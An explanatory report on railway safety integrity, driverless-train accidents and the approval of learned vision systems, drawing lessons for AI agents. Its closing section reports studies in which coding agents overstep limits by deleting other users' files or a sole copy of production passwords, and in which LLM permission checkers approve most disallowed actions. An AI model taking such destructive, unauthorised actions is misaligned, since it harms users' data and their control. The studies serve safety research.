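An explicit estimate can produce a tolerable hazard rate, the highest frequency at which a hazard may occur, usually stated per hour of operation. Engineers divide this rate among the functions whose failure could cause the hazard. Each function's share determines its safety integrity level (SIL), on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures of one function |
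|---|---|---|
| Basic Integrity | 10⁻⁵ or more | Up to 11 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Functions that keep trains apart are typically SIL 4. The intervals in the table are very long, but a railway has many devices. If 1,000 axle-counter sections each failed dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, one such failure would happen somewhere on the railway about every 11 years.

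Engineers can calculate rates this low for random faults, such as a component wearing out. Suppose that two computers check each other, and that either one alone would fail dangerously at a rate λ. The pair becomes dangerous only if the second computer fails before the system has detected the first fault and forced a safe state. If this takes a time T, the combined rate is approximately

2λ²T

With λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and T = 1 hour, the result is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Two fairly ordinary computers together can therefore meet a SIL 4 target if their faults are independent.

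The calculated rate depends heavily on that assumption. If one failure in a hundred affected both computers at once, for example through a shared power supply, joint failures would occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 500 times the calculated rate and too high for SIL 4.

A systematic fault comes from a mistake in the specification, design, software or installation. Every copy of the product can contain it, and it causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. NEN considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of such errors, so EN 50129 controls them through working methods. Higher safety integrity levels call for more demanding design and checking techniques and greater independence between the people involved.

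A SIL 4 label on software therefore indicates how rigorously its makers worked. Nobody has shown by measurement that the software fails less than once in 100 million hours, and testing for that long is impractical. The same difficulty affects AI agents. The label also gives no assurance against attackers, since NEN does not intend integrity levels to apply to security. If an attack could foreseeably affect safety, the engineers must consider it in their risk assessment and record the countermeasures in the safety case.

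EN 50129 also has rules for complex equipment that its makers did not develop to railway safety standards, such as an industrial computer. Here "complex" means that engineers have no complete and deterministic model of how the equipment works. If it performs only part of a safety-related function, they may treat it as a black box, but must identify the dangerous ways in which it could fail. For each one, they have three options under the 2018 text:

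- show that the failure cannot credibly happen;
- provide a complete safety demonstration for the equipment at the required level;
- have something outside the equipment counter the failure and force a safe state in time.

A language model would fit this description of complex equipment. By the logic of EN 50129, which was not written for AI agents, the third option looks the most promising for them because nobody can yet fully describe how a large model will behave. That option would still require a list of dangerous failures and a safe state for each.

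### What a change sets off

A safety case applies to particular versions of a system. When the system changes, the 2018 text requires engineers to assess the effect on safety, starting at the life-cycle phase the change affects. They must also review the safety plan and update the hazard log. A new sensor on the M3 might affect only the installation evidence, while a new counting method would reopen the generic product case and could affect every line that relies on it.

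According to Weits and Stanghellini, any change after approval invalidates the safety case unless the project repeats the assessment and approval or shows that the change is insignificant. Projects tend to leave an approved system alone because insignificant changes are hard to identify. Known bugs accumulate in a list, and staff may work around them for years, as the signallers did with the faulty approach distances.

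This caution conflicts with cybersecurity, where a delay can leave a known weakness open to attackers. NEN acknowledges that the need to release security fixes quickly is in tension with the need to test and approve safety software thoroughly. Weits and Stanghellini suggest keeping security updates separate from safety functions where possible. For black-box equipment, NEN requires a plan for managing product changes, which could include disabling automatic updates. An agent whose supplier can replace the underlying model remotely would need a similar control.

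Older equipment does not have to meet every new edition of the standard. BSI explains that after a partial modification, the new part may comply with the current edition and the rest with the previous one. The system as a whole then does not comply with any single edition.

The evidence can also go out of date even if nobody modifies the equipment. Trains get heavier, staff find shortcuts, and components may fail more often than predicted. Operators therefore have to keep checking, through failure reports and accident investigations, whether the original assessment's assumptions still hold. O'Sullivan's checklist requires projects to keep their records for the system's service life plus five years, partly so that investigators can use them.

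Weits and Stanghellini propose keeping the hazard log, version records and test evidence up to date all the time, so that a safety case is a snapshot of work already done, perhaps only ten pages long. Each new version would then take less effort to prepare for assessment, although an assessor would still have to judge any significant change.

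## What has gone wrong on driverless lines?

Accidents on automated lines show which assumptions behind an approval can prove false. In Yokohama and Washington, equipment failed during ordinary service, well inside the operating domain. In Tokyo, an earthquake pushed a train to the edge of its domain. In Kuala Lumpur, two trains collided after staff had taken over one that could no longer drive itself.

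### A train that left in the wrong direction

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction, ran about 24 m and hit the buffer at the end of the track at 25 km/h. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021), 17 of the 25 passengers were injured, 12 of them seriously. The buffer was designed for impacts at up to 10 km/h, so the train hit it with about six times the energy it was meant to absorb.

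The weather was clear, and the train had shuttled along the line all day without trouble. Two wires controlled the direction of its motors, one live for outbound running and the other for inbound. The outbound wire had been rubbing against a steel rail inside an equipment compartment. Its insulation wore through, and the wire short-circuited and broke.

Under the fail-safe principle, a broken wire should stop a train. It didn't stop this one, because when neither wire was live, the motor controllers kept the last direction they had received.

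The outbound wire broke during an outbound trip less than an hour before the accident. The memory still held "outbound", so the train carried on normally and the fault stayed hidden. At the far terminus the inbound wire, which was intact, went live and the train returned to Shin-Sugita. When the control system then ordered outbound running again, the inbound wire went dead, but the broken outbound wire did not go live. The memory therefore kept the motors set to inbound, and the train moved towards the buffer.

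Before a departure, station equipment requested a signal from the train confirming its direction. The signal came from a different circuit, the one that selects which end's driving desk is in use. That circuit had switched correctly, so the station equipment received the expected signal and sent the command to depart. The designers had originally planned to report the state of the motor wires. They changed this because a train that overshoots a platform has to creep backwards, and the two directions would then have differed.

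### Why train protection did not stop it

The train took about eight seconds to reach 25 km/h, and the brakes came on only after the impact. Two protective functions might have applied them sooner.

A check for trains rolling backwards compared the rotation of the wheels with the direction command, but it worked only if one of the two direction wires was live. The fault that sent the train backwards therefore also disabled the check.

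The other was a strict speed limit near the buffer, meant for arriving trains that fail to stop. The train picked up this limit through an antenna at its leading end. Because the system treated the train as outbound, it was using the antenna at the end furthest from the buffer, which was still receiving a limit of 40 km/h. When the train hit the buffer, that antenna was 86 mm short of the zone where the stricter limit applied. Even if the antenna had reached the zone, the equipment would have needed about half a second to recognise the new signal.

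Six other Japanese operators ran unattended trains at the time. On all their lines, the equipment compared several indications of direction, including the one held by the motor controllers, and would not move the train if the indications did not match. The Yokohama line's older trains were also safe from this fault, because their motor controllers had no memory and would not have run without a direction command.

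The new trains combined a switching circuit based on the older Yokohama trains with a motor controller used on ordinary railways. Both had good records. The controller's supplier assumed that a command for power would reach the controller only after another circuit had checked the direction, as happens on ordinary trains. The trains' manufacturer thought that the memory was used only in braking.

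The manufacturer also regarded the check for rolling backwards as an important protection against collisions, while its supplier considered it a subsidiary function that did not count as train protection. The operator and the manufacturer held 32 design review meetings, and there were another 31 meetings that included equipment suppliers, but nobody at these meetings examined what would happen if a direction wire broke. The Board also found that the operator and the manufacturer each thought the other was leading the design.

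These were, in effect, application conditions that nobody had written down. A formal hazard analysis might have exposed them, but the Board noted that Japanese firms rarely did one for domestic trains. The operator has since changed the motor software so that the train cannot take power without a live direction wire. The train now reports the state of the motor wires, and it brakes if its wheels turn while both wires are dead.

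Something similar could happen with an AI agent if a guard took the agent's record of a command as proof that the command had worked. It would be safer to check the file, account or machine that the command was supposed to change.

### A train that the signals lost

The collision in Washington on 22 June 2009 also happened in ordinary service, but with an operator in the cab. A Red Line train under automatic control hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the moving train's operator, who had applied the emergency brake too late to prevent it.

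The stationary train was on a track circuit that had stopped detecting trains. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that faulty equipment was producing a stray signal that looked like an empty track's. The control system therefore kept telling the following train to proceed. Fail-safe design protects against the loss of a signal, but this fault produced a signal when there should have been none.

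The transit authority had seen a similar failure in 2005, when trains near Rosslyn narrowly avoided two collisions. Its engineers then developed a better test for track circuits, but the authority did not make sure staff used it across the network. After the 2009 accident, operators drove all trains by hand. Automatic running returned to the Red Line in December 2024 and to the other lines during 2025.

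An operator on board gave little protection here. On a line where trains normally drive themselves, the operator has to notice that the system is wrong and react within the distance they can see. Train protection systems exist partly because that distance is often too short.

### An earthquake at the edge of the domain

Tokyo's Nippori-Toneri Liner is a driverless line on a viaduct. Its rubber-tyred trains run on concrete, and small horizontal wheels steer them along guide rails at the sides. On 7 October 2021, a magnitude 5.9 earthquake derailed a train just outside Toneri-koen station. Eight of the 29 people on board were hurt, none seriously as far as investigators could establish.

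The Japan Transport Safety Board's *鉄道事故調査報告書* (2023), its report on the derailment, reconstructs the sequence from the train's recorder and the control system's logs.

| Time | Event | Train speed |
|---|---|---|
| 22:41:30.0 | Train leaves the station | 0 km/h |
| 22:41:39.0 | Earthquake warning sounds in the control centre | 33.5 km/h |
| 22:41:42.0 | Controller presses the button that stops all trains | 43 km/h |
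| 22:41:44.4 | Emergency brake comes on | 49 km/h |
| 22:41:47.9 | Steering wheels climb onto the guide rail | 31.5 km/h |
| 22:41:50.1 | Front wheels leave the running track | About 19 km/h |
| 22:41:52.0 | Line's own seismometers trigger an automatic stop | Under 10 km/h |
| 22:41:53.4 | Train comes to a stand | 0 km/h |

The line had two defences against earthquakes. Its own seismometers stopped trains and cut the power automatically, but only after strong shaking reached them, and by then the train had derailed. The national early warning came 13 seconds sooner, but it only sounded an alarm, and a controller had to press a button. The controller did so within three seconds, as the rules required.

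The Board calculated that an automatic link between the warning and the brakes would have stopped the train about 40 m earlier, possibly before it reached the points where it derailed. Some danger would have remained, because in the same calculation the train was still moving at about 14 km/h when the shaking was strongest. The operator has since installed the automatic link.

The trouble came from how the train and the track moved together. Recent inspections had found nothing wrong with either. At this spot the viaduct carries three tracks instead of two, on a wide deck supported by a single tall pier. It sways about once a second, the same rate at which the cars naturally rock from side to side. In the Board's simulations, the steering wheels rose above the guide rail under every clearance the investigators tried when the viaduct's rocking was included, but the lower set of wheels, which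 steers the train through points, never did without that rocking.

Japanese designers check that trains will stay on the track in an earthquake as strong as those likely to hit a structure a few times in its life. At this site, the estimated ground motion exceeded that level for vibrations lasting between half a second and one second. The train had therefore left its operating domain, but no instrument on board could have shown this beforehand. Ishida and Ogawa (2024) write in *Derailment Accident of an Automated Guideway Transit due to Great Earthquake* that investigators realised from the accident that rubber-tyred trains running between side walls can derail much like ordinary ones.

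The weakness will take years to remove. In May 2025, the Tokyo transport bureau submitted a plan to install extra guide plates at the site by the end of fiscal 2026 and dampers on five of the viaduct's columns by the end of fiscal 2028. Until then, the line relies on stopping trains sooner and on better emergency procedures.

### When staff take over

The derailed train had stopped, which is normally a safe state, but the passengers were still in danger. The seismometers had cut the power, and five trains had stopped between stations. The controllers wanted to bring each one slowly to a platform. About twelve minutes after the earthquake, they had the power restored around the derailed train without checking whether it was still on the track. Sparks flew from the power rails, and smoke came in through the open windows.

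The controllers had some warning, because a passenger had already used the emergency intercom to report that someone was bleeding from the head and to ask them to move the train to the next station. But the train had no cameras inside, and its track camera appears to have lost its connection before the earthquake. Passengers carried the injured person to a car further back to get away from the smoke. Staff reached the train 32 minutes after the earthquake, although it had travelled only about 170 m from the platform.

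The operator's rules already called for staff to inspect the whole line on foot after shaking this strong. Because an inspection would take more than ten minutes, the rules also called for immediate evacuation, but they did not explain how to evacuate or when power could be turned back on. In March 2023, the bureau revised its manual to keep power off until staff have checked every train and the whole line. It holds regular drills on the new procedure.

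In Kuala Lumpur, the danger also came from moving a train that had stopped safely. At 18:26 on 24 May 2021, one of the two onboard control computers failed on a train on the driverless Kelana Jaya line, according to Selangor Journal, which gives the most detailed account of the official inquiry. Staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot under the control of the second computer. That computer failed at 20:13, leaving the train stranded in a tunnel between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. The control centre could no longer drive it.

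A member of staff then had to drive the train manually to Dang Wangi station, where it could return to automatic mode. To protect that train, controllers held another at KLCC under a "manual route reservation". The driver went north instead of south. After about ten minutes, the controllers released the other train, which had 213 people on board, without reliable confirmation that the first was back under automatic control. The two trains collided in the tunnel at 20:33. More than sixty passengers were seriously injured, according to Malay Mail (2021), and six went into intensive care.

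The day after the crash, the transport minister blamed the driver alone, as The Nation's *LRT train mishap* (2021) reported, but the inquiry found that both the driver and the control centre had missed critical procedures. The driver should have reported the number of each track section at intervals but did not, the minister said in Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021). These reports could have shown the controllers that the train was going the wrong way. The minister also said the controllers had lifted the reservation "prematurely", in the words of Malaysiakini's *MOT*.

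The head of the inquiry found no fault with the trains' maintenance, but said there should have been a checklist. He also pointed out that the computers seldom fail. The rarity of failures probably made the handover more dangerous, since staff get little practice at it. The inquiry made 23 recommendations. Its head was the most senior official in the transport ministry, so it was less independent of government than the Japanese investigations.

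On paper, the stranded train had three layers of protection: a driver who knew the route, regular reports of its position, and the reservation that held the other train. Any one of them could probably have prevented the collision. But all three depended on the same few people knowing where the train was and which way it was heading, so they could fail together.

### Comparing the accidents

The table lists the assumption that failed in each case. The Tokyo accident appears twice because the derailment and the smoke had different causes.

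| Accident | Position relative to the domain | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yokohama, 2019 | Inside | If the train confirms its direction, its motors are set to that direction |
| Washington, 2009 | Inside | If a track circuit shows no train, the track is empty |
| Tokyo, 2021: derailment | At the edge | The guide rails will hold the train in any earthquake it is likely to meet |
| Tokyo, 2021: smoke | Degraded mode | A stopped train is fit to receive power and move |
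| Kuala Lumpur, 2021 | Degraded mode | Staff know where a manually driven train is and which way it is going |

The accidents inside the domain suggest that a line can appear to be within its limits when it isn't. In Yokohama and Washington, the equipment checked a condition before letting the train move, but the check passed because it relied on an indirect sign that no longer matched the condition. More checks of the same kind would not have helped, but a second, different measurement might have, such as the comparison of directions on the other Japanese lines.

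Knowing the limits did not help much in Tokyo either, because there was too little time to act. The controller responded correctly to the warning, but the train derailed eleven seconds after the alarm. If a system can leave its operating domain within seconds, its fallback has to start without waiting for a person.

In degraded mode, people had more time but less information, and they had lost the automatic enforcement that normally limits the effect of a mistake. Stopping was fairly safe in both Tokyo and Kuala Lumpur. The later harm came from the decision to restart, which is harder to automate because someone must first work out what state the train is in. A stopped AI agent may pose the same problem if nobody knows which of its actions have already taken effect.

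### What the accidents say about risk

These accidents do not show whether driverless lines are more dangerous than conventional ones. They stand out because they were unusual and investigators explained them well. The Japanese board treated the Yokohama accident as exceptionally rare and knew of no earlier case of an unattended train running in reverse.

One accident gives little information about the underlying rate, even for a single line. The Yokohama line had run without staff on its trains since 1994, so it had one such accident in about 25 years. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from one accident in about 4.5 years to one in nearly 1,000 years. The line is also in this comparison because it had an accident, which makes its record look worse than that of a line picked at random.

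Comparing two groups of lines would take far more data. Suppose driverless and conventional lines ran the same number of train-kilometres, and one group had twice the accident rate of the other. Researchers would need about 70 accidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Serious collisions on modern metros are too rare to reach that number quickly. Studies could include minor incidents, such as passengers caught in doors, but these may have different causes from serious collisions, and operators may not all record them the same way.

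Researchers would also have to decide which accidents count. In Kuala Lumpur, a train under manual control collided with one running automatically on a driverless line. In Washington, the moving train was running automatically with an operator on board.

Driverless lines tend to be newer, and many have platform screens, so even a clearly lower accident rate could come from the screens, newer equipment or better-protected track. A fair test would compare driverless and conventional lines of similar age and design, or follow the same line before and after it became driverless.

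## How do railways handle driverless running on open lines?

An open line is a railway that people, vehicles and animals can get onto. Roads cross it at level crossings, trees can fall across it, and fog can hide whatever is ahead. Most of the safeguards that replace a metro driver depend on segregated track, so an open line needs another way to watch the track ahead. Engineers mostly expect this to be a vision system built with machine learning, whose software learns to recognise objects from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules.

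Open lines therefore raise much the same problem as general-purpose agents, whose builders do not control the surroundings either.

### What runs today

The mining company Rio Tinto runs driverless trains that carry iron ore across Western Australia. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) cites a 2018 report that the company had gained accreditation for them. The trains carry no passengers and cross thinly populated areas, so few people are near them.

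Passenger services on open lines are further behind. A chart in the conference talk *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025) sorts rail automation by its grade and by how constrained its surroundings are. The systems shown in use include Rio Tinto's trains and the driverless metros in Nuremberg and Paris. For highly automated trains in less constrained surroundings, the chart shows only research and development.

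A Dutch trial in 2025 came closer to ordinary railway conditions. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 49 runs by a passenger train between Hengelo and Enschede, about 392 km in all, on a main line that other trains were using. The train drove itself between yards and platforms, coupled to other trains and shut itself down. It used cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, to look for signals and obstacles. It carried no passengers. A safety driver stayed on board, and a remote driver in Utrecht could take over.

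In static tests, the system commanded a stop when a person was on or very near the track, and reduced speed when the person was slightly further away. If the vision system failed, the train applied its full service brake and could not move again until the system recovered. On moving runs, the train consistently stopped at least 15 m short of obstacles, which included buffer stops and other trains.

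The main weakness was detection range. In good daylight in a yard, the train detected people at 50 to 70 m and other trains at 70 to 90 m. The line's speed limit is 125 km/h, and at that speed a train with the braking figures used earlier for a metro (a 2-second delay, then 1.0 m/s²) needs about 670 m to stop. To stop within 70 m, it could go no faster than 36 km/h. A train cannot steer around an obstacle, so detection is most valuable when it reaches further than the stopping distance, as CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains* explains.

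Most of the runs took place in daylight, in dry or mildly wet weather. Braakman and colleagues leave night running, severe weather and failure handling to later work.

Signals can be hard to see too. British drivers should be able to see a signal for 4 to 8 seconds before passing it, or from 220 to 440 m away at 125 mph. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) describes a quick check in which a detector trained on OSDaR23, a public set of railway images, found nothing in pictures taken 400 m from green signals. OSDaR23 is mainly meant for other tasks, such as finding tracks and obstacles, so this result reflects the available data more than the limits of cameras. Europe's Rail's *Release of the Open Data Set* (2026) also reports a shortage of open railway data on rare, safety-critical events.

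The technology has advanced recently. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) rated it at level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where it had been for two decades. Braakman and colleagues rated the core functions of their train at about level 6, which is still well short of a product in service.

### The safe.trAIn project

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to work out how a learned vision system for a driverless regional train could be approved. The project wrote an example safety case for obstacle detection and had it assessed. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe what the project achieved in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. Both work for Siemens, which sells trains and signalling.

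The system had to detect people on the track and heavy obstacles that could injure passengers in a collision, such as trees, cars and rocks. According to Zeller, the project aimed to be as good overall as a human driver, and translated this into a target of missing no more than 1% of the obstacles the train meets.

This target is much looser than those for train protection. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, missing 1% of obstacles means one miss per million hours, which is a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 4. The project could justify the figure only by comparison with drivers, who also miss obstacles.

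Engineers can at least test a target of missing fewer than 1% of obstacles. If a detector finds the obstacle in all of 299 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that it meets the target. They must then show that the trials represent what the train will meet, which requires a defined operating domain.

The safe.trAIn project based its system's requirements, tests and safety case on the operating domain, which has to cover weather such as fog and heavy rain, and the kinds of object the train may encounter. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a vision system with a much simpler domain, which inspects welds in a factory. Experts could define acceptable images by their brightness, a rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and a shift of up to 5 mm. Nobody can describe everything that might be on a railway track with a few numbers like these, so safe.trAIn gathered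 several kinds of evidence that its description of the domain was sufficiently complete.

### How the project built its safety argument

Zeller and Schnitzer started from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", which are known ways learned software can undermine safety, such as inaccurate labels in the training data and poor performance when an image changes slightly. They argue that the system is safe enough if engineers have dealt with every concern on the list.

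For each one, they work out what it means for this train, set a checkable requirement, and collect evidence. "Lack of robustness", for example, might become a requirement to detect a person at a stated distance in fog, with test results as the evidence. Experts often have to choose the pass mark by judgement, because it is unclear how a given test score affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer also acknowledge that such lists may be incomplete.

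The design Zeller describes combines cameras, LiDAR and a map, and uses both learned and conventional detectors. The engineers also tested whether the learned software had acquired the concepts of a vehicle and a person on the rails. The two concepts received identical scores, which suggested that the software was partly responding to something the pictures had in common, such as the setting.

Existing methods were adequate for many of the concerns, including labelling errors, hardware problems and software integration. The project could not show that it had dealt with four others:

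- Simulated images. Engineers use them because real accidents are rare, but the project could not show that the gap between simulated and real images was small enough.
- Corner cases. Someone has to find the unusual situations within the domain and test them, and the train needs a reliable way to recognise scenes unlike its training data.
- Uncertainty. The project did not address how to measure and monitor the model's uncertainty.
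- Data drift. Methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed since training, but the project did not apply them to its train.

Most of these gaps concern what happens when actual conditions differ from the data, and the limits of the operating domain matter most in those cases.

The project also set aside the concern that objects might change over time. Zeller and Schnitzer reason that "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". This is reasonable for people, but new kinds of vehicle may well appear at level crossings over several decades. Fraunhofer's *Railway AI Systems* recommends that everyone involved keep reviewing the scope of use, partly because railway equipment stays in service for so long. If engineers retrain the model to account for such changes, they also have to consider whether its approval still holds.

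### Detecting what lies outside the domain

A driverless train needs a way to detect things its designers did not plan for. The safe.trAIn project tried PROWL, a method Zeller outlines. For each kind of object in the operating domain, PROWL stores typical visual features extracted by a large general-purpose image model. It then marks any part of a new image that matches none of them.

In one example, PROWL picked out a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was in the domain for that test. It did not need pictures of trolleys. It can also mark familiar things as unknown when their usual features are hidden, as may happen with a person in an unusual pose. This error is fairly safe if the train responds by slowing down.

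The signal box, a harmless building beside the track, shows why detecting unfamiliar objects is not enough. A real line passes many things that nobody listed, and a train that braked for all of them would hardly move. The system therefore also has to work out whether the object is on the track, and Zeller notes that telling such objects from the background is difficult. The more dangerous mistake is to miss an unfamiliar object, which may happen if it looks enough like something harmless. Zeller and Schnitzer still list reliable detection of unfamiliar objects as something a safety case would need.

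### Should engineers describe the train or the route?

Some researchers think a conventional operating domain is the wrong starting point for railways. Part of their case comes from *Insights from Railway Professionals* (Hunter, McDermid and Burton, 2025), which reports interviews of 45 to 75 minutes with eight current and former railway workers in Britain. The interviewees were recruited through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, and included drivers, people who had designed routes, and union safety staff.

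All the participants thought driving a train differs fundamentally from driving a car. Two explained that a train driver has to know about signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres before reaching them. Learning a first route typically takes 13 to 18 months. The participants welcomed aids such as head-up displays but had little desire to see drivers removed.

They also said that safety depends on signallers, guards and the upkeep of embankments as well as on the driver. One pointed out that closing a line creates other risks, because some passengers will travel by car instead. A fallback that is safe for the train can therefore move some of the risk to the roads.

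Eight people recruited through a union cannot represent the industry, and a drivers' union has an interest in keeping drivers. The interviews are better evidence of what drivers need to know than of whether automation would be safe.

Hunter and colleagues propose an operational domain model, which lists the hazards any system would meet in a particular place, rather than the conditions one system can handle. The model is part of SACRED, their seven-step method for developing safety measures for automated railways. Its main example is an imaginary, fully automated version of Berlin's S-Bahn.

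One reason they give for the change is the "state explosion" problem. With a conventional domain, engineers ask whether the train can run in rain, in the dark, and in both together. Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions produce 1,024. A domain model would simply list rain and darkness as requirements.

This makes the document shorter, but it does not remove the combinations. A camera that works in rain and in darkness may still fail when it is both raining and dark, so the two conditions have to be tested together. The proposal's focus on the route is probably more useful. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, which continues the work on SACRED, argues that automation should be specific to a route because most of what surrounds a line stays the same from day to day. This would limit the combinations to those that occur on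 that route, but each new route would need its own analysis, much as drivers have to learn each route they drive.

The terms are not yet settled. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which introduced SACRED, used "operational domain model" as another name for the operating domain.

Tonk and Boussif, whose 2022 paper Hunter and colleagues cite, considered a different choice, between an operational design domain and an operational envelope. The envelope, an idea from shipping, also covers how people and automation share the work. Louhichi and Sassi (2023), in *New Definition and Specification of Operational Design Condition for Autonomous Railway System*, similarly add the current capabilities of the system and of the people involved. A description of only the weather and the track would miss these factors. For example, a foggy line might be within a train's limits while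 a remote driver is available, but outside them when the radio link fails.

### What existing standards can cover

The CENELEC standards described earlier do not explain how to approve learned software. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, the newer software standard, EN 50716, discusses AI only in general terms in an annex. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (October 2026) still found no standardised way to certify deep learning, the kind of machine learning that most vision systems use.

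A possible way round this is to use learned software only for perception. It would use cameras and other sensors to detect obstacles and estimate how far away they are. Conventional software would then decide whether to slow down, stop or use the emergency brake. Engineers could approve that conventional software, the interlocking and the train protection under existing standards, because none of them would use machine learning.

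The perception part would need another standard, such as UL 4600, an American one for autonomous products. Its users have to identify the hazards that come from autonomy, state the operating domain, and explain how each stage from sensing to braking contributes to the hazards and what reduces the risk. It was written mainly with road vehicles in mind, but its scope is wider.

In this design, each perception module has two channels that work in different ways, such as a neural network and conventional image processing. If the channels disagree, the module either reports the more cautious result or signals a failure, and the train slows or stops. Depending on the fault, a remote driver may take over, or someone may have to board the train.

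On this reasoning, freight trains and metros could be approved for open lines, but high-speed passenger trains could not. As of 2022, experiments had tested obstacle detection only at speeds up to 120 km/h. The argument also does not cover drivers' ability to notice odd noises and smells that may indicate a fault, and nobody knows how to specify a replacement for that experience.

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, quantify the risk of a design of this type for slow driverless freight trains. They combine the outputs of three independent modules, each with two channels, by voting. They conclude that engineers can have high confidence in the detection function even with realistic errors in the learned software.

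The result depends on the channels failing for different reasons, as it does with the paired computers in a signalling safety case. Suppose that in clear weather two channels each miss one obstacle in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a hundred. If thick fog prevents both from detecting anything 2% of the time, the combined miss rate rises to about 3%.

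### What the Europe's Rail analysis found

Removing the driver also affects parts of the train unrelated to vision. *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (Foreste, Viacava and colleagues, 2025), the Europe's Rail analysis mentioned earlier, covers three onboard modules for driverless main-line trains. One drives the train, another reacts to incidents in place of the crew, and the third stores and exchanges data. For each output, the engineers asked what would happen if it were missing, wrong, early or late.

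The team first looked for hazards that existing rules or a comparable reference system already controlled. ETCS deals with excessive speed and with trains passing the end of their movement authority. Many other rules assume that a driver is present, and none covers driverless running in complex railway surroundings. The team considered driverless metros as a reference system but used them only as inspiration, because their operation and surroundings differ too much from those of a main line. The team had to estimate the risk explicitly for most hazards.

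Its main finding is that the analysis could not confirm that the driving module would be safe with only Basic Integrity. The designers wanted this level so that the same equipment could also work in trains with drivers. The tolerable failure rate was 10⁻⁹ per hour for starting to open the doors (SIL 4) and 10⁻⁷ per hour for controlling traction and braking (SIL 2). The team suggested adding independent protection or having the incident module supervise the dangerous outputs.

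The calculated targets already assume that equipment and staff outside the three modules will prevent some accidents. The team turned these assumptions into application conditions for others to meet.

Current European rules for the passenger alarm assume that someone can answer it, which may not hold on an unattended train. The alarm sounds in the cab, and the train brakes if the driver does not respond within ten seconds. Without a driver, the alarm could go to a control centre, but the connection may not work everywhere. If nobody answers and the train brakes, it may stop in a tunnel with a fire on board. The team left this question open.

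An earlier project had identified some of the problems with the driving module. The project's safety engineers gave the designers their list of hazards but had little further contact with them, and several problems remained in the next version of the specification.

### The cost of each workaround

When a railway cannot simplify the surroundings, it can limit what its automated trains are used for. The Dutch train ran without passengers, and Rio Tinto's trains carry ore. This puts fewer people at risk, but it excludes ordinary passenger services, where automation could do most to relieve the shortage of drivers.

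Adding sensors can help if they fail for different reasons, but it costs money and can cause more unnecessary stops. If two sensors each raise a false alarm once in 100 hours and the train brakes for either, it will stop unnecessarily about once every 50 hours.

A slower train doesn't need to see as far ahead. The Dutch runs averaged 8 km, which takes under 4 minutes at 125 km/h and more than 13 minutes at 36 km/h, not counting stops. The lower speed may be acceptable in a yard or for a train returning to its depot, but on a busy main line it would hold up the trains behind.

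The remaining option is to keep a person on the train or at a remote desk. Someone on board can deal with passengers and unexpected faults but still costs a salary, and may have little time to react when supervising automation, as the Washington collision showed. A remote driver can cover several trains unless they all need help at once, which is most likely in a storm.

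## Why is an operating domain hard to define for a general-purpose agent?

Even an open railway has a fixed track, known trains and a single purpose. A general-purpose agent has none of these, so anyone defining its operating domain must first work out which conditions to include.

### What a usable domain needs

An operating domain is useful only if people and equipment can act on it. Railway practice suggests three requirements:

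- People can list the conditions. A metro's list covers its route, slopes, speed limits, train types and guaranteed braking rate.
- A test shows in time whether the conditions hold. Train protection checks the train's speed several times a second.
- Engineers know how the system behaves while the conditions hold. They can calculate the stopping distance at every point on the line before it opens.

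Metros do not meet these requirements perfectly, as the Yokohama and Tokyo accidents showed, but investigators could work out afterwards which assumption had failed.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's domain in much the same way, as a certified set of world states with a yes-or-no check. In its example, a carer sends a robot to three rooms, and the check blocks one visit because that room is closed for a clinical procedure. The check works because a building has a short list of rooms, but a general-purpose agent's surroundings have no such list.

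### What a request leaves out

People tell agents what they want in ordinary language and seldom mention what the agent should leave alone. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets, without saying whose files. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, describe an agent that proposed to delete another user's files after such a request. A separate permission checker, also a language model, approved the deletion. When the researchers added that only the user's own files could be deleted, the checker blocked the same action.

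Three widely used coding agents attempted 128 tasks of this kind. They proposed 143 actions that the benchmark's answer key did not allow, and the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of these actions, depending on the product. In 132 of the 143 cases, the rule that the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. An agent cannot follow a rule nobody gave it, but a user can still lose files as a result, and real users have many expectations they never write down.

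*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of obvious rubbish, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the settings file. In a larger set of scenarios, removing the statement of what the user had agreed to raised Claude Code's rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1%.

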